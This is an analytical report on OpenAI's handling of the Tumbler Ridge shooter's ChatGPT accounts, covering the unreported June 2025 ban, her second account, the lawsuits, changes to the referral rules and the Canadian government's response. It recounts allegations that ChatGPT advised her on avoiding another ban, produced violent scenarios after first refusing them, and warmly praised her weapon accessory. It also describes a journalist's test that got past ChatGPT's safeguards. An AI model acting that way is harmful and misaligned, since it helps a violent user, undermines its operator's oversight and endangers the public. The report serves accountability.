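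That information could have counted for or against calling the police. Mother Jones notes that suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings, so a reviewer trained in threat assessment might have become more worried. A reviewer without that training might have seen a distressed teenager who was mainly a danger to herself, and for whom a visit from armed police could make things worse. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 summary that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If it already followed that practice in June, its policies on self-harm and violence would have conflicted for a user who seemed both suicidal and violent.

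OpenAI had reason to be cautious. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms." A false alarm could have sent police to the home of a 17-year-old who had written a violent story. The reviewers also had to decide without knowing what would happen later.

But the reviewers' uncertainty was also a reason to ask someone who knew more. OpenAI had the conversations, the RCMP had the history of visits and guns, and neither had access to the other's information. OpenAI required its own staff to establish that a threat was credible and imminent before they told anyone, which left the assessment to people who knew almost nothing about the user's life. One leader in American threat assessment told Mother Jones that organizations in this position worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves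 out of it," even after documenting the concern. He was describing a general pattern, but the reported debate at OpenAI fits it.

O'Leary defended the decision as "based on what we could see at that time." This cannot be the whole explanation, because she conceded that the same conversations would lead to a referral under the revised criteria. Her concession deserves somewhat less weight because she wrote it 16 days after the attack, when it would have been almost impossible for any company to say it would stay silent again.

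Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI's leaders most likely did not call the police because they stuck to a strict rule. This is less damning than the plaintiffs' version, but it does not excuse much. The company had written the rule and could have made an exception. If the Journal's sources are right, its leaders followed the rule even after some employees had warned them that this user might hurt people.

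### Records that could settle the dispute

A federal judge has ordered the release of the chat records with most redactions removed, The News International reported on December 6. The June 2025 conversations should show whether Van Rootselaar mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, and so whether the threat was specific, as the plaintiffs claim. They will not show how much the reviewers read, which could matter a great deal because, according to McIntyre, the shooter exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

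OpenAI's internal records would have to answer the rest:

- The record of the flag would show which messages set it off and whether "planning" was a finding or only part of a category's name.
- The written referral criteria for June 2025 would show whether reviewers had to find a plan or only a risk. They might also differ by country, since the person who knows OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that the triggers for referrals can vary with local regulation.
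- The reviewers' notes and the messages among the dozen employees would show who recommended calling the RCMP, how strongly, and what the others said in reply.
- The final decision, with the approval rules and reporting lines of the time, would show whether Lehane, his staff or Altman had any part in it.

The police may not have all of this. CFJC Today reported that the RCMP obtained a court order on March 6 for ChatGPT records from both accounts. The constable who applied for it wrote that, as far as he knew, OpenAI was not under investigation for the offence. His request focused on the shooter's conversations, and nothing in it suggests he was investigating how the company had handled them.

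British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. OpenAI is challenging the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, a 2026 report by The Canadian Press.

The lawsuits are the most direct way to find out who made the decision, because the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question the reviewers and executives under oath. In a November filing that McIntyre described, they argued that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, where the federal court sits. But the plaintiffs would first have to defeat OpenAI's motions to dismiss. If they lose, the main remaining ways to find out would be the privacy investigation and the coroner's inquest.

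## The second account and what ChatGPT told the shooter

After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, she opened a second one and was still using it on the day of the attack, according to Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who has read parts of her conversations. His reporting raised a new accusation against OpenAI, that ChatGPT had advised and encouraged her before the attack.

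### How a banned user could return

A company can keep out a banned user only if it recognizes her new account, usually from something it shares with the old one. That is hard for a free service that asks new users for little information. Blocking too broadly would also shut out people who merely share a computer with a banned user. Checking everyone's identity documents would work better, but hundreds of millions of users would lose some privacy.

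OpenAI says Van Rootselaar evaded its system for catching returning users, as The Canadian Press reported in February. The plaintiffs say there was no real safeguard to evade.

"Evaded" suggests that she defeated a working barrier. OpenAI has not publicly explained what its system checked or how she got past it. If she simply signed up again, the plaintiffs' description is more accurate.

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* gives them some support by reporting that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people to open new accounts after the company deactivated their old ones. That advice would be reckless for someone banned over violence, though harmless for someone who had lost an account over a billing problem. There is no sign that anyone gave it to Van Rootselaar.

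Follman wrote in Mother Jones that he created a new account in about 60 seconds while testing ChatGPT in April 2026. But OpenAI had not banned him, so there was no reason for its system to stop him.

Two other details look worse for the company. OpenAI found the second account within about two weeks of the police naming the shooter, so it apparently held information that could connect the account to her. According to Follman's reporting, she also told ChatGPT on the second account that OpenAI had banned the first. OpenAI was already scanning conversations for misuse, and it would have been sensible to scan for statements like this too.

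The plaintiffs probably overstate their case if they mean that OpenAI had no system at all, because the public evidence is equally consistent with a weak system.

### What Follman read

Follman published the first public account of the conversations on September 24, 2026. The Canadian news site The Tyee republished it in November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026).

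Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that he did not disclose his sources. Whoever showed him the conversations may have had a stake in the lawsuits, and portions they selected could make ChatGPT look worse than the whole record would.

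Follman said the two accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious. Van Rootselaar had also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. That combination matters because OpenAI's approaches to self-harm and to violence could lead its reviewers toward opposite responses.

According to The Canadian Press, Follman reported that OpenAI closed one account because the shooter had sought advice about mass-killing scenarios at a "famous real-world mall." If this was the first account, as the sequence suggests, she had named a possible target by June 2025. O'Leary had implied that such details were missing, so the report makes it easier to believe the plaintiffs' claim that the threat was "specific." It does not show that the threat was credible, because a teenager in a remote town might have been fantasizing about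 a place she had only seen online. Much would depend on whether she could have got there.

It is also unclear how Follman learned the reason for the ban. He reported that ChatGPT had explained it to her on the second account, but a chatbot does not normally have access to a company's enforcement records. If his reporting relies on that exchange, ChatGPT may have guessed the reason from what she had told it.

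The chatbot also reportedly advised her on how to avoid another ban, which Follman called "quite astonishing." If that is true, ChatGPT was helping her evade the OpenAI system that had caught her in June.

Follman said ChatGPT sometimes pushed back or refused to engage, but that the shooter got around the refusals. In at least one exchange, it declined to produce a violent scenario and then produced it, with details about weapons and casualties. A safeguard that a user can overcome moments later offers little protection, though it may still deter someone less determined.

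Follman reported more conversations in November. Citing several unnamed sources, he wrote that ChatGPT had called a weapon accessory she had made "super cute" and later gave her advice about it, according to The Canadian Press. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) also mentions an allegation that the chatbot joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuits, says ChatGPT told her how to make 3D-printed guns, whereas the two Canadian reports describe accessories.

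Her last exchanges with ChatGPT, on February 10, were about the timing of past school shootings, Vennavally-Rao reported. Most people who ask about that subject are students, journalists or worried parents, so the questions alone would not have revealed an attack. Someone who knew the user's history would have read them very differently, but OpenAI says it had not connected this account to the one it had banned.

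### OpenAI's silence and its defence

Follman said he sent OpenAI several rounds of detailed questions and asked for interviews, but the company declined to answer any questions about his reporting. It did not respond to The Canadian Press in September either. Solomon's office said he had not known of the specific conversations, although OpenAI had told him seven months earlier that the second account existed.

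OpenAI gave a fuller answer in its motion to dismiss. It filed the motion weeks before the unredacted text became public on December 7, according to IT之家. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarized TechCrunch's reporting on the filing. Bot Mutiny added that this defence does not necessarily deny what the chatbot is accused of having told her.

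These numbers are useful because OpenAI has the full record, and they make it hard to argue that ChatGPT gave her whatever she wanted. But the reports do not include the total number of prompts, though earlier coverage put her messages in the thousands. If she sent 4,000, ChatGPT refused almost half of them; if she sent 20,000, it refused about one in eleven. The refusal count also includes any refusal that ChatGPT reversed when she tried again. The answers ChatGPT did give her matter more than either number.

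The refusals could even hurt OpenAI. Each one means that ChatGPT treated a request as one it should not fulfil, so 1,800 from one person would be a striking pattern. They may help explain why OpenAI flagged and banned the first account, if most came from there. But if many came from the second account, OpenAI will have to explain why they did not lead it to the same person again.

OpenAI also disputes a claim that its updates in fall 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that she had received a series of "safe-completion" responses, in which the model tries to help as much as it safely can without fulfilling a dangerous request. She then wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after that.

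This is good evidence that the updates frustrated her, but weaker evidence that they made her safer, since she may have taken the same requests to another company's chatbot. The drop in her use also doesn't show what she used ChatGPT for. A heavy user could cut back by 90 percent and still have many conversations, and according to Follman, she returned to ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

### Whether OpenAI ever flagged the second account

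OpenAI has not said whether its automated system flagged the second account. Follman has asked, along with what the company did if it had.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI discovered the account only after the police named the shooter does not answer him. It means that nobody at the company had connected the account to Van Rootselaar before then. The system could still have flagged the account without identifying its user, and staff could have read the conversations without realizing that OpenAI had already banned her.

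If OpenAI's system did not flag the second account, it missed material similar to what it had caught in June, perhaps because of the advice ChatGPT had reportedly given her. Changing the referral threshold would not have fixed that failure of detection, because no person would have seen the case. If the system flagged the account but nobody reviewed it, OpenAI may have had too few staff or put the account too low in the queue. It would be worst for the company if reviewers read the second account and again decided not to call the police. That decision would have come closer to the attack, and Altman apologized only for not reporting the account banned in June.

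No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's staff read the second account before the shooting. O'Leary's use of "discovered" suggests that they did not, but she did not explicitly rule it out, though she easily could have.

The full logs alone would not settle this, even if the court unsealed them, because a flag would appear in OpenAI's internal records instead. The coroner's inquest is another possible source, and according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the police investigation does not limit it.

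### Follman's test of ChatGPT

Five months before he reported on the shooter's conversations, Follman tested how ChatGPT would respond to someone who seemed to be planning a mass shooting. On April 14, 2026, he created a free account and spoke to the chatbot in voice mode, basing his questions on his research into hundreds of attacks. He never told it directly that he meant to kill anyone, though he wrote that he "came awfully close."

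On the first account, ChatGPT answered his harmless questions about guns but resisted once he hinted at something else. When he asked similar questions on a new account, it gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics in about 20 minutes, along with a good deal of encouragement. Its safeguards took effect later in the conversation, but he got past them once more before they held. He could not explain why the two accounts had produced such different results.

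Follman showed the whole exchange to a threat-assessment expert, who spoke anonymously. The expert judged the method valid and called the results "very disturbing." He said young people planning such attacks are often torn about killing others and themselves, and he was troubled that almost nothing in ChatGPT's responses addressed those doubts. Someone who notices them, he said, should ask what is wrong and urge the young person to tell an adult.

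By that standard, refusing a request is only part of an adequate response. It is unclear from the count alone whether OpenAI's 500 recommendations of professional help met the rest of the standard or were stock lines that Van Rootselaar learned to ignore.

OpenAI told Follman that it does not tolerate any use of its products to help carry out violence, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. It declined to answer his questions about the test, including whether its system had flagged his account.

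The test shows that ChatGPT could fail badly in April 2026, two months after the attack. It doesn't show how often, because Follman ran it only once, over two accounts, and the safeguards largely worked on one of them. He also knew far more about mass shootings than most users would, so another journalist might have got nothing harmful, though someone with months to spare might have got more. He used voice mode, which may not have behaved like typed chat, and he didn't check how much of the advice was available through a web search. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since then, so his result is weak evidence about the current models.

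### From failing to report to the product's own conduct

While the public knew only about the ban, people argued over whether OpenAI should have told the police about the danger it had seen. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) summarized the claim in April as negligence in failing to report the shooter. The suits also alleged that she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, but the public had seen almost none of the conversations.

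If Follman's account is accurate, OpenAI was also a participant, because its product answered the shooter. A referral might have led police to visit her, but a stricter reporting rule would not have changed ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT encouraged her, OpenAI could share the blame even if it was right not to call the police in June.

The new accusation is harder to prove in one respect, because the plaintiffs would need to show that ChatGPT made the attack easier for Van Rootselaar to plan or made her more willing to carry it out. She was already interested in mass violence and could have found much of the information elsewhere. Follman reported that, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had discussed the case of a Texas teenager who had fantasized with ChatGPT about shooting teachers and classmates. OpenAI did not contact the authorities, and he is not known to have hurt anyone since.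 One case proves little, but it suggests that such conversations do not always end in an attack.

OpenAI had some warning that its users might become violent. In late April 2025, weeks before the review of Van Rootselaar's first account, it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it gave the information to the police on its own initiative. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse the company of knowing about earlier attacks linked to ChatGPT and doing nothing about the risk. OpenAI denies wrongdoing in the Florida case.

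The plaintiffs also blame the design of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT for much of 2025. They allege that it tended to agree with users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that flatter them or confirm their views. A model trained to earn high ratings can therefore learn to please users when it should challenge them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

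Sycophancy is an annoyance for most users, but it could be dangerous for someone fantasizing about murder. A friend would probably be alarmed by the fantasy, whereas a sycophantic chatbot might treat it as a creative project. The reported "super cute" remark is the kind of response the plaintiffs have in mind. The refusals are evidence against their claim but do not disprove it, since a model can refuse some requests and still respond to the rest with warmth and approval.

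In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, although paying subscribers could still choose the older model. The claim therefore fits the first account better than the later months of the second, unless she subscribed. OpenAI's own evidence may help the plaintiffs, because if Van Rootselaar complained that the newer updates were worse, she may have found that earlier versions went along with her more readily.

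Other plaintiffs are suing over what ChatGPT told its users. By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death lawsuits, including the 30 new ones from Tumbler Ridge, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

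## How OpenAI changed its rules for reporting users to police

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to police since June 2025, and says it would now report the shooter's first account. Its reviewers no longer need a user to reveal a target, a means and a time, but they must still find the danger credible and imminent. OpenAI has published only short summaries of how they decide.

### What OpenAI told the public before the shooting

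On August 26, 2025, OpenAI summarized its policy in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post mostly about users in emotional distress. When users were planning to harm others, OpenAI sent their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team could ban the account, and the company might report an imminent threat to the police.

OpenAI did not mention any outside specialists taking part in these reviews. It was consulting more than 90 physicians at the time, but apparently about how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, not about which users to report.

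OpenAI also did not explain in the post which police it would call. *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, an article on the German technology site heise online, asked whether it meant the police where the user lived or where the company had its headquarters. OpenAI could call the user's local police only if it knew the user's location. Canadians could learn from the post that OpenAI sometimes reported users, but not whether it would ever contact the RCMP.

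### The letter of February 26

OpenAI had changed the rule by the time O'Leary wrote to Solomon, but it is unclear when. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental-health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and that it had changed its referral protocol in "the past several months." The new criteria could therefore have taken effect at any time up to the company's meeting with ministers on February 24. Global News asked for the exact date while reporting *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before.

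If OpenAI loosened the rule in the fall of 2025, it had months before the attack to review accounts it had banned without referring them to police, including Van Rootselaar's. If it did so after February 10, the shooting probably prompted the change, and "several months" describes the consultation better than the new rule. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI reopened old cases before Solomon asked it to in March.

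The main change is that OpenAI no longer requires a user to have stated a target, means and timing before it reports them to police. Reviewers used to look for a plan in the conversations, but now they ask whether the user may soon hurt someone, even without one. This change is sensible because people planning an attack have no particular reason to tell a chatbot all the details.

O'Leary still wrote of "an imminent and credible risk," the other half of the old test. But a few lines later she described the new criteria as covering a "potential risk of imminent violence," which is a much lower standard, since almost any alarming conversation carries a potential risk. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so it is hard to know which phrase is closer to what its reviewers apply.

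O'Leary wrote that mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Law enforcement experts helped refine the criteria, but she did not list them among those who help with individual cases. Experts can only help with a case if OpenAI's staff have recognized it as difficult.

### The first account under the old rule and the new one

In June 2025 the case ended with a ban because, by O'Leary's account, the reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning.

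The case would begin the same way under the new rule, with a flag, a human review and a ban. But the lack of a stated plan would not by itself rule out a referral. The reviewers could ask a behavioural expert to assess a user who had spent several days on scenarios of gun violence. They could also consider her age and any signs of distress, if the conversations revealed them. They might well decide to call the RCMP.

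That makes it plausible that OpenAI would refer the account today, as O'Leary said, but she did not explain how the account would meet the rest of the test. The danger must still be imminent, and Van Rootselaar did not attack until eight months later. OpenAI may now use "imminent" loosely, to mean that violence could come at any time. Or its reviewers may have seen something in June that worried them but did not count as planning.

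Hindsight is another possible explanation. Anyone at OpenAI who reviewed the account in late February knew what its owner had done. A fairer test would have been to remove her name, mix the record with other flagged accounts and give them all to reviewers who did not know the case. O'Leary did not write that OpenAI had done this.

Outsiders could not check her statement either. In September, Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The court-ordered release of the conversations will help, but outsiders would also need the written criteria to know what OpenAI would do with those conversations.

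### The March commitments

The day after the letter, Solomon complained that it lacked "a detailed plan" for carrying out its commitments, Global News reported. After a video call with Altman on March 4, he announced that Altman had agreed to several measures. Many of them repeated the letter, as BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted, and none changed the referral threshold.

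OpenAI also committed to applying its new standards to past cases. According to Solomon's statement, carried by CKOM, Altman confirmed that the company would review its previously flagged cases and promptly report to the RCMP any that it should have referred. This could matter more than any change to future reviews, because OpenAI presumably still had records of users it had banned for violent content without telling anyone, and some of them might still be dangerous.

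But an OpenAI spokesperson who described the call to BetaKit did not specifically confirm the retroactive review, so the public evidence for that commitment is mostly a minister's account of a private conversation.

Altman also agreed to give Solomon a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its policies. *OpenAI's safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* (2026), an opinion article reposted by QOSHE, describes a further commitment to give Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement access to the company's safety office. In his statement, Solomon said only that OpenAI was "assessing" how to include such experts in reviews of high-risk Canadian cases, which it could do without ever letting one of them see a case.

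### The April post

OpenAI gave its fullest public account of the process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it posted on April 28, the evening before the families sued. The post, which Futurism called "balmy," did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI flags accounts using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about the content, lists of blocked terms and a method that matches uploaded files against known ones. The staff who review a flagged account also consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation.

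Investigators in this last stage rate the overall risk using "structured criteria." OpenAI did not publish these, but the term usually means a fixed set of questions every investigator must answer. Such a list makes decisions more consistent and leaves a record of how staff reached them, which would be useful in a dispute like the one over the June 2025 decision.

OpenAI wrote that if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, "we notify law ..." In August it had written only that it "may" do so. The company has kept most of its discretion despite the firmer wording, because it still decides which risks are imminent and credible.

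The criterion still covers only harm to others. For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI said it may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and it promised a feature that would let adults choose someone to notify if they seemed to need support.

| Version | What a case must show | Who reviews it | Whom OpenAI contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | Credible and imminent planning of serious violence | OpenAI staff | Police; it considered the RCMP in this case |
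| August 2025 post | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | A small team trained on the usage policies | Possibly police, with no country specified |
| February 2026 letter | An imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | OpenAI staff, with mental-health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | Police, with direct contacts promised for Canada |
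| April 2026 post | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | Trained staff, then a deeper investigation of serious cases, with the same experts | Police; sometimes parents or, later, a trusted contact |

### Steps short of calling the police

OpenAI announced more changes on October 30, mostly to what it does before or instead of referring a user to police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes these measures and points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs it will look for.

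Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her in June 2025, and her mother could have learned of the ban from a similar alert without police involvement. But the two would have needed linked accounts, and OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that fall.

ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The rule will inconvenience historians and journalists, but it does not depend on recognizing a dangerous user, which OpenAI had failed to do with the second account.

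### The referral figures

OpenAI disclosed in the October post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little over two a day among hundreds of millions of users.

The figure is the best available evidence that OpenAI is using its referral process, but it does not show whether the new criteria made a difference. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether referrals increased. OpenAI also did not report which countries the cases came from, how many led to arrests or how many involved threats to specific people. The total may include cases from the retroactive review, and it does not separate them from new ones.

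The number of accounts OpenAI bans for violence would also help to test its claim that it would now report Van Rootselaar. If thousands of users a month write violent scenarios for days, as she did, 200 referrals a quarter would suggest that OpenAI still doesn't report most of them and might not report her. The claim would be easier to believe if only a few dozen users a month did this.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave the FBI information about him, which the FBI sent to Brazil's justice ministry.

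The Brazilian case only weakly supports the figure. Rijo reports that the man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around June 20. OpenAI must have referred him before then, so his was not one of the 200 referrals from July to September. He had also allegedly identified a victim, so the case does not show whether OpenAI now reports users who have not identified one. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

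The case shows more clearly whom OpenAI contacts. To report a user in Brazil, the company went through the American authorities, which takes longer than calling the local police. The delay could matter in an emergency. O'Leary promised Canada direct contacts, which would remove the need to go through the American authorities.

OpenAI separately publishes figures on government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account data other than content, 62 of 75 requests for content and one of 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, the number of requests rose to 620 for account data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

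These are requests from the authorities, not referrals. Some of the increase could come from referrals, because police who receive a tip may return with a legal order for more data from the account. It could also come from growth in ChatGPT's use, or from more police officers learning that they can request data.

The same page lists 126,597 child exploitation reports that OpenAI made in six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI published an exact count of these reports but only a rounded minimum for its referrals to police.

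Police figures would be better evidence than the company's own. The RCMP's confirmation in February does not provide such evidence, because it concerned only OpenAI's contact with police after the attack, as *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

### British Columbia's complaint and OpenAI's reply

The province sued in September, partly because it was dissatisfied with what OpenAI had done since the apology. A subheading in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) states that the promised safety reforms "were never delivered," but the article itself reports only Sharma's broader criticism that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps for the people affected. That criticism is partly about help for the town, which OpenAI could neglect while improving its referral process.

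The province has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, which suggests it doesn't think the company has already fixed the problem.

OpenAI replied that it "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials" and to continuing its safety work, but its reply did not list anything it had done. A spokesperson was slightly more specific in April and told NPR that the company had "already strengthened" its safeguards, including how ChatGPT responds to distress and connects people with local support.

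OpenAI has made some reforms, so the claim that none arrived is too strong. On May 7, nine days after the April post, it began to release the feature it had promised for adults, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It expanded its alerts to parents in July and has made referrals. Solomon said in April that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

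The province's position is better supported on the promises that mattered most to Canada. OpenAI may have finished reviewing its old cases and got better at catching returning users, but its public statements give little reason to be confident that it did either.

### Voluntary promises and outside checks

OpenAI made all these commitments voluntarily, although under heavy pressure from ministers. Global News noted that, in February, Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. OpenAI could therefore raise its referral threshold again without breaking that law. Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that Eby objected to companies setting their own thresholds when there are "no apparent consequences" for failing to meet them.

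British Columbia claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, according to Parminder Kumar Sharma, a commentator who read the complaint. OpenAI's August 2025 policy post is the most relevant to this claim because it came out before the attack, but OpenAI wrote there only that it "may" make a referral. No court has ruled on the claim yet.

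The commitments also differ in how easily outsiders can check them:

- **Direct contact with Canadian police.** The RCMP could confirm whether it has a named contact at OpenAI and whether anyone has used it. This is a practical improvement, since OpenAI had to ask the province for an RCMP contact after the attack. It would speed up a referral, but it would not affect the decision to make one.
- **Local crisis resources.** Anyone in Canada can test this by asking ChatGPT for help. In August 2025 it gave users in the United States and Britain the names of national helplines and sent people elsewhere to an international directory. O'Leary promised local helplines "when a user's location is known," so someone who hides their location may still get the general list.
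- **Detection of returning users.** This is hard to test fairly, because a researcher would first have to get banned. OpenAI could publish how many banned users it catches opening new accounts, though it would not know how many it misses. The report promised to Solomon should at least describe the system.
- **The thresholds for automated flags.** O'Leary promised to assess these periodically. They determine how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it, which is a separate matter from the referral threshold. Lowering them would give reviewers more cases to read, including many harmless ones. She did not promise to lower them, publish them or assess them on a fixed schedule, so only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could tell whether anything had changed.
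- **The retroactive review.** OpenAI knows how many old cases it reopened, and the RCMP should know how many it received. Either could publish the number without identifying anyone.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data," but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. With those two figures, Canadians could see how often OpenAI closes an account over violence and how often it also tells the RCMP.

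## The Canadian government's response and the AI Safety Institute review

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar to the police, and no federal regulator oversaw how the company made such decisions. Ministers first tried to change OpenAI's practices through public pressure. In June 2026 they introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate large chatbot services but not require them to report dangerous users. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December.

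### The February meeting

OpenAI's safety staff met Solomon and his colleagues on the evening of February 24. *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Solomon had expected them to explain their referral threshold and bring "some concrete solutions." He was disappointed that they brought no concrete proposals. "Of course a failure occurred here," he told reporters the next morning.

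Justice Minister Sean Fraser said ministers expected changes from OpenAI and warned that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes." Osman (2026) reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* that Fraser also saw problems in how the company assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. Credibility and imminence were the two main conditions in OpenAI's referral threshold, and the company kept both when it loosened its criteria.

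The government did not yet have a firm plan for carrying out Fraser's threat. It was drafting a privacy bill and an online-harms bill but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Taylor Owen, a McGill University researcher on the government's AI task force, had recommended including AI platforms in both.

Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree was milder, saying that OpenAI was cooperating with the investigation and had been transparent about its practices. But he thought technology companies in general were doing too little about the information they held. Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner urged the government to be less reactive and put a policy in place quickly. She said her party would work on a bill, but not at the expense of free speech online.

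### The demand to reopen old cases

Solomon was not satisfied with O'Leary's letter, which came two days after the meeting, so he took the matter up with Altman by video call. The call most likely took place on March 4, the day before Eby's call with Altman, though some coverage gives only the month. Solomon later said he had told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down." Altman agreed to several measures, including a direct contact for the RCMP.

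Solomon also wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Taken literally, this was a huge request, covering flags that staff had never reviewed as well as cases they had closed. Solomon probably cared most about Canadian users whom OpenAI had banned for violent content without telling the police.

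The one-year limit went back to about March 2025, so it covered Van Rootselaar's ban and any similar decisions from the same months. It excluded people banned earlier, who could still be dangerous.

Altman told Solomon that the reassessment was already under way. If so, Solomon's request achieved less than it seemed to. OpenAI would not comment on the request, and Solomon had no legal power to enforce it or check the results.

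The demand could also complicate prosecutions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on Charter rights, explains that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. A company that reads its users' messages for its own reasons is not normally acting for the state. But if the RCMP charged someone after a referral from this review, a defence lawyer could argue that OpenAI had searched the old messages because a minister told it to. Altman's claim that the work had already begun would help the prosecution counter that argument.

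### The AI Safety Institute's review

Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) to examine OpenAI. The federal government created the institute in November 2024 to study the risks of the most advanced AI systems and gave it an initial $50 million over five years. It is not related to the American body with the same initials.

The AI Safety Institute is mainly a research program within the federal industry department, where a dedicated office coordinates policy and international work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two research streams. In one, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds outside experts. In the other, the AI Safety Institute works with the National Research Council on projects the government chooses. At the time of the note, it had started 13 of these, on subjects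 such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

Neither the note nor the institute's website mentions any power to demand a company's records, order changes to its practices or fine it. The institute works with AI developers by agreement and has signed one with the Canadian company Cohere. It could therefore review OpenAI only with OpenAI's consent, which the company had good reason to give while ministers were threatening to legislate.

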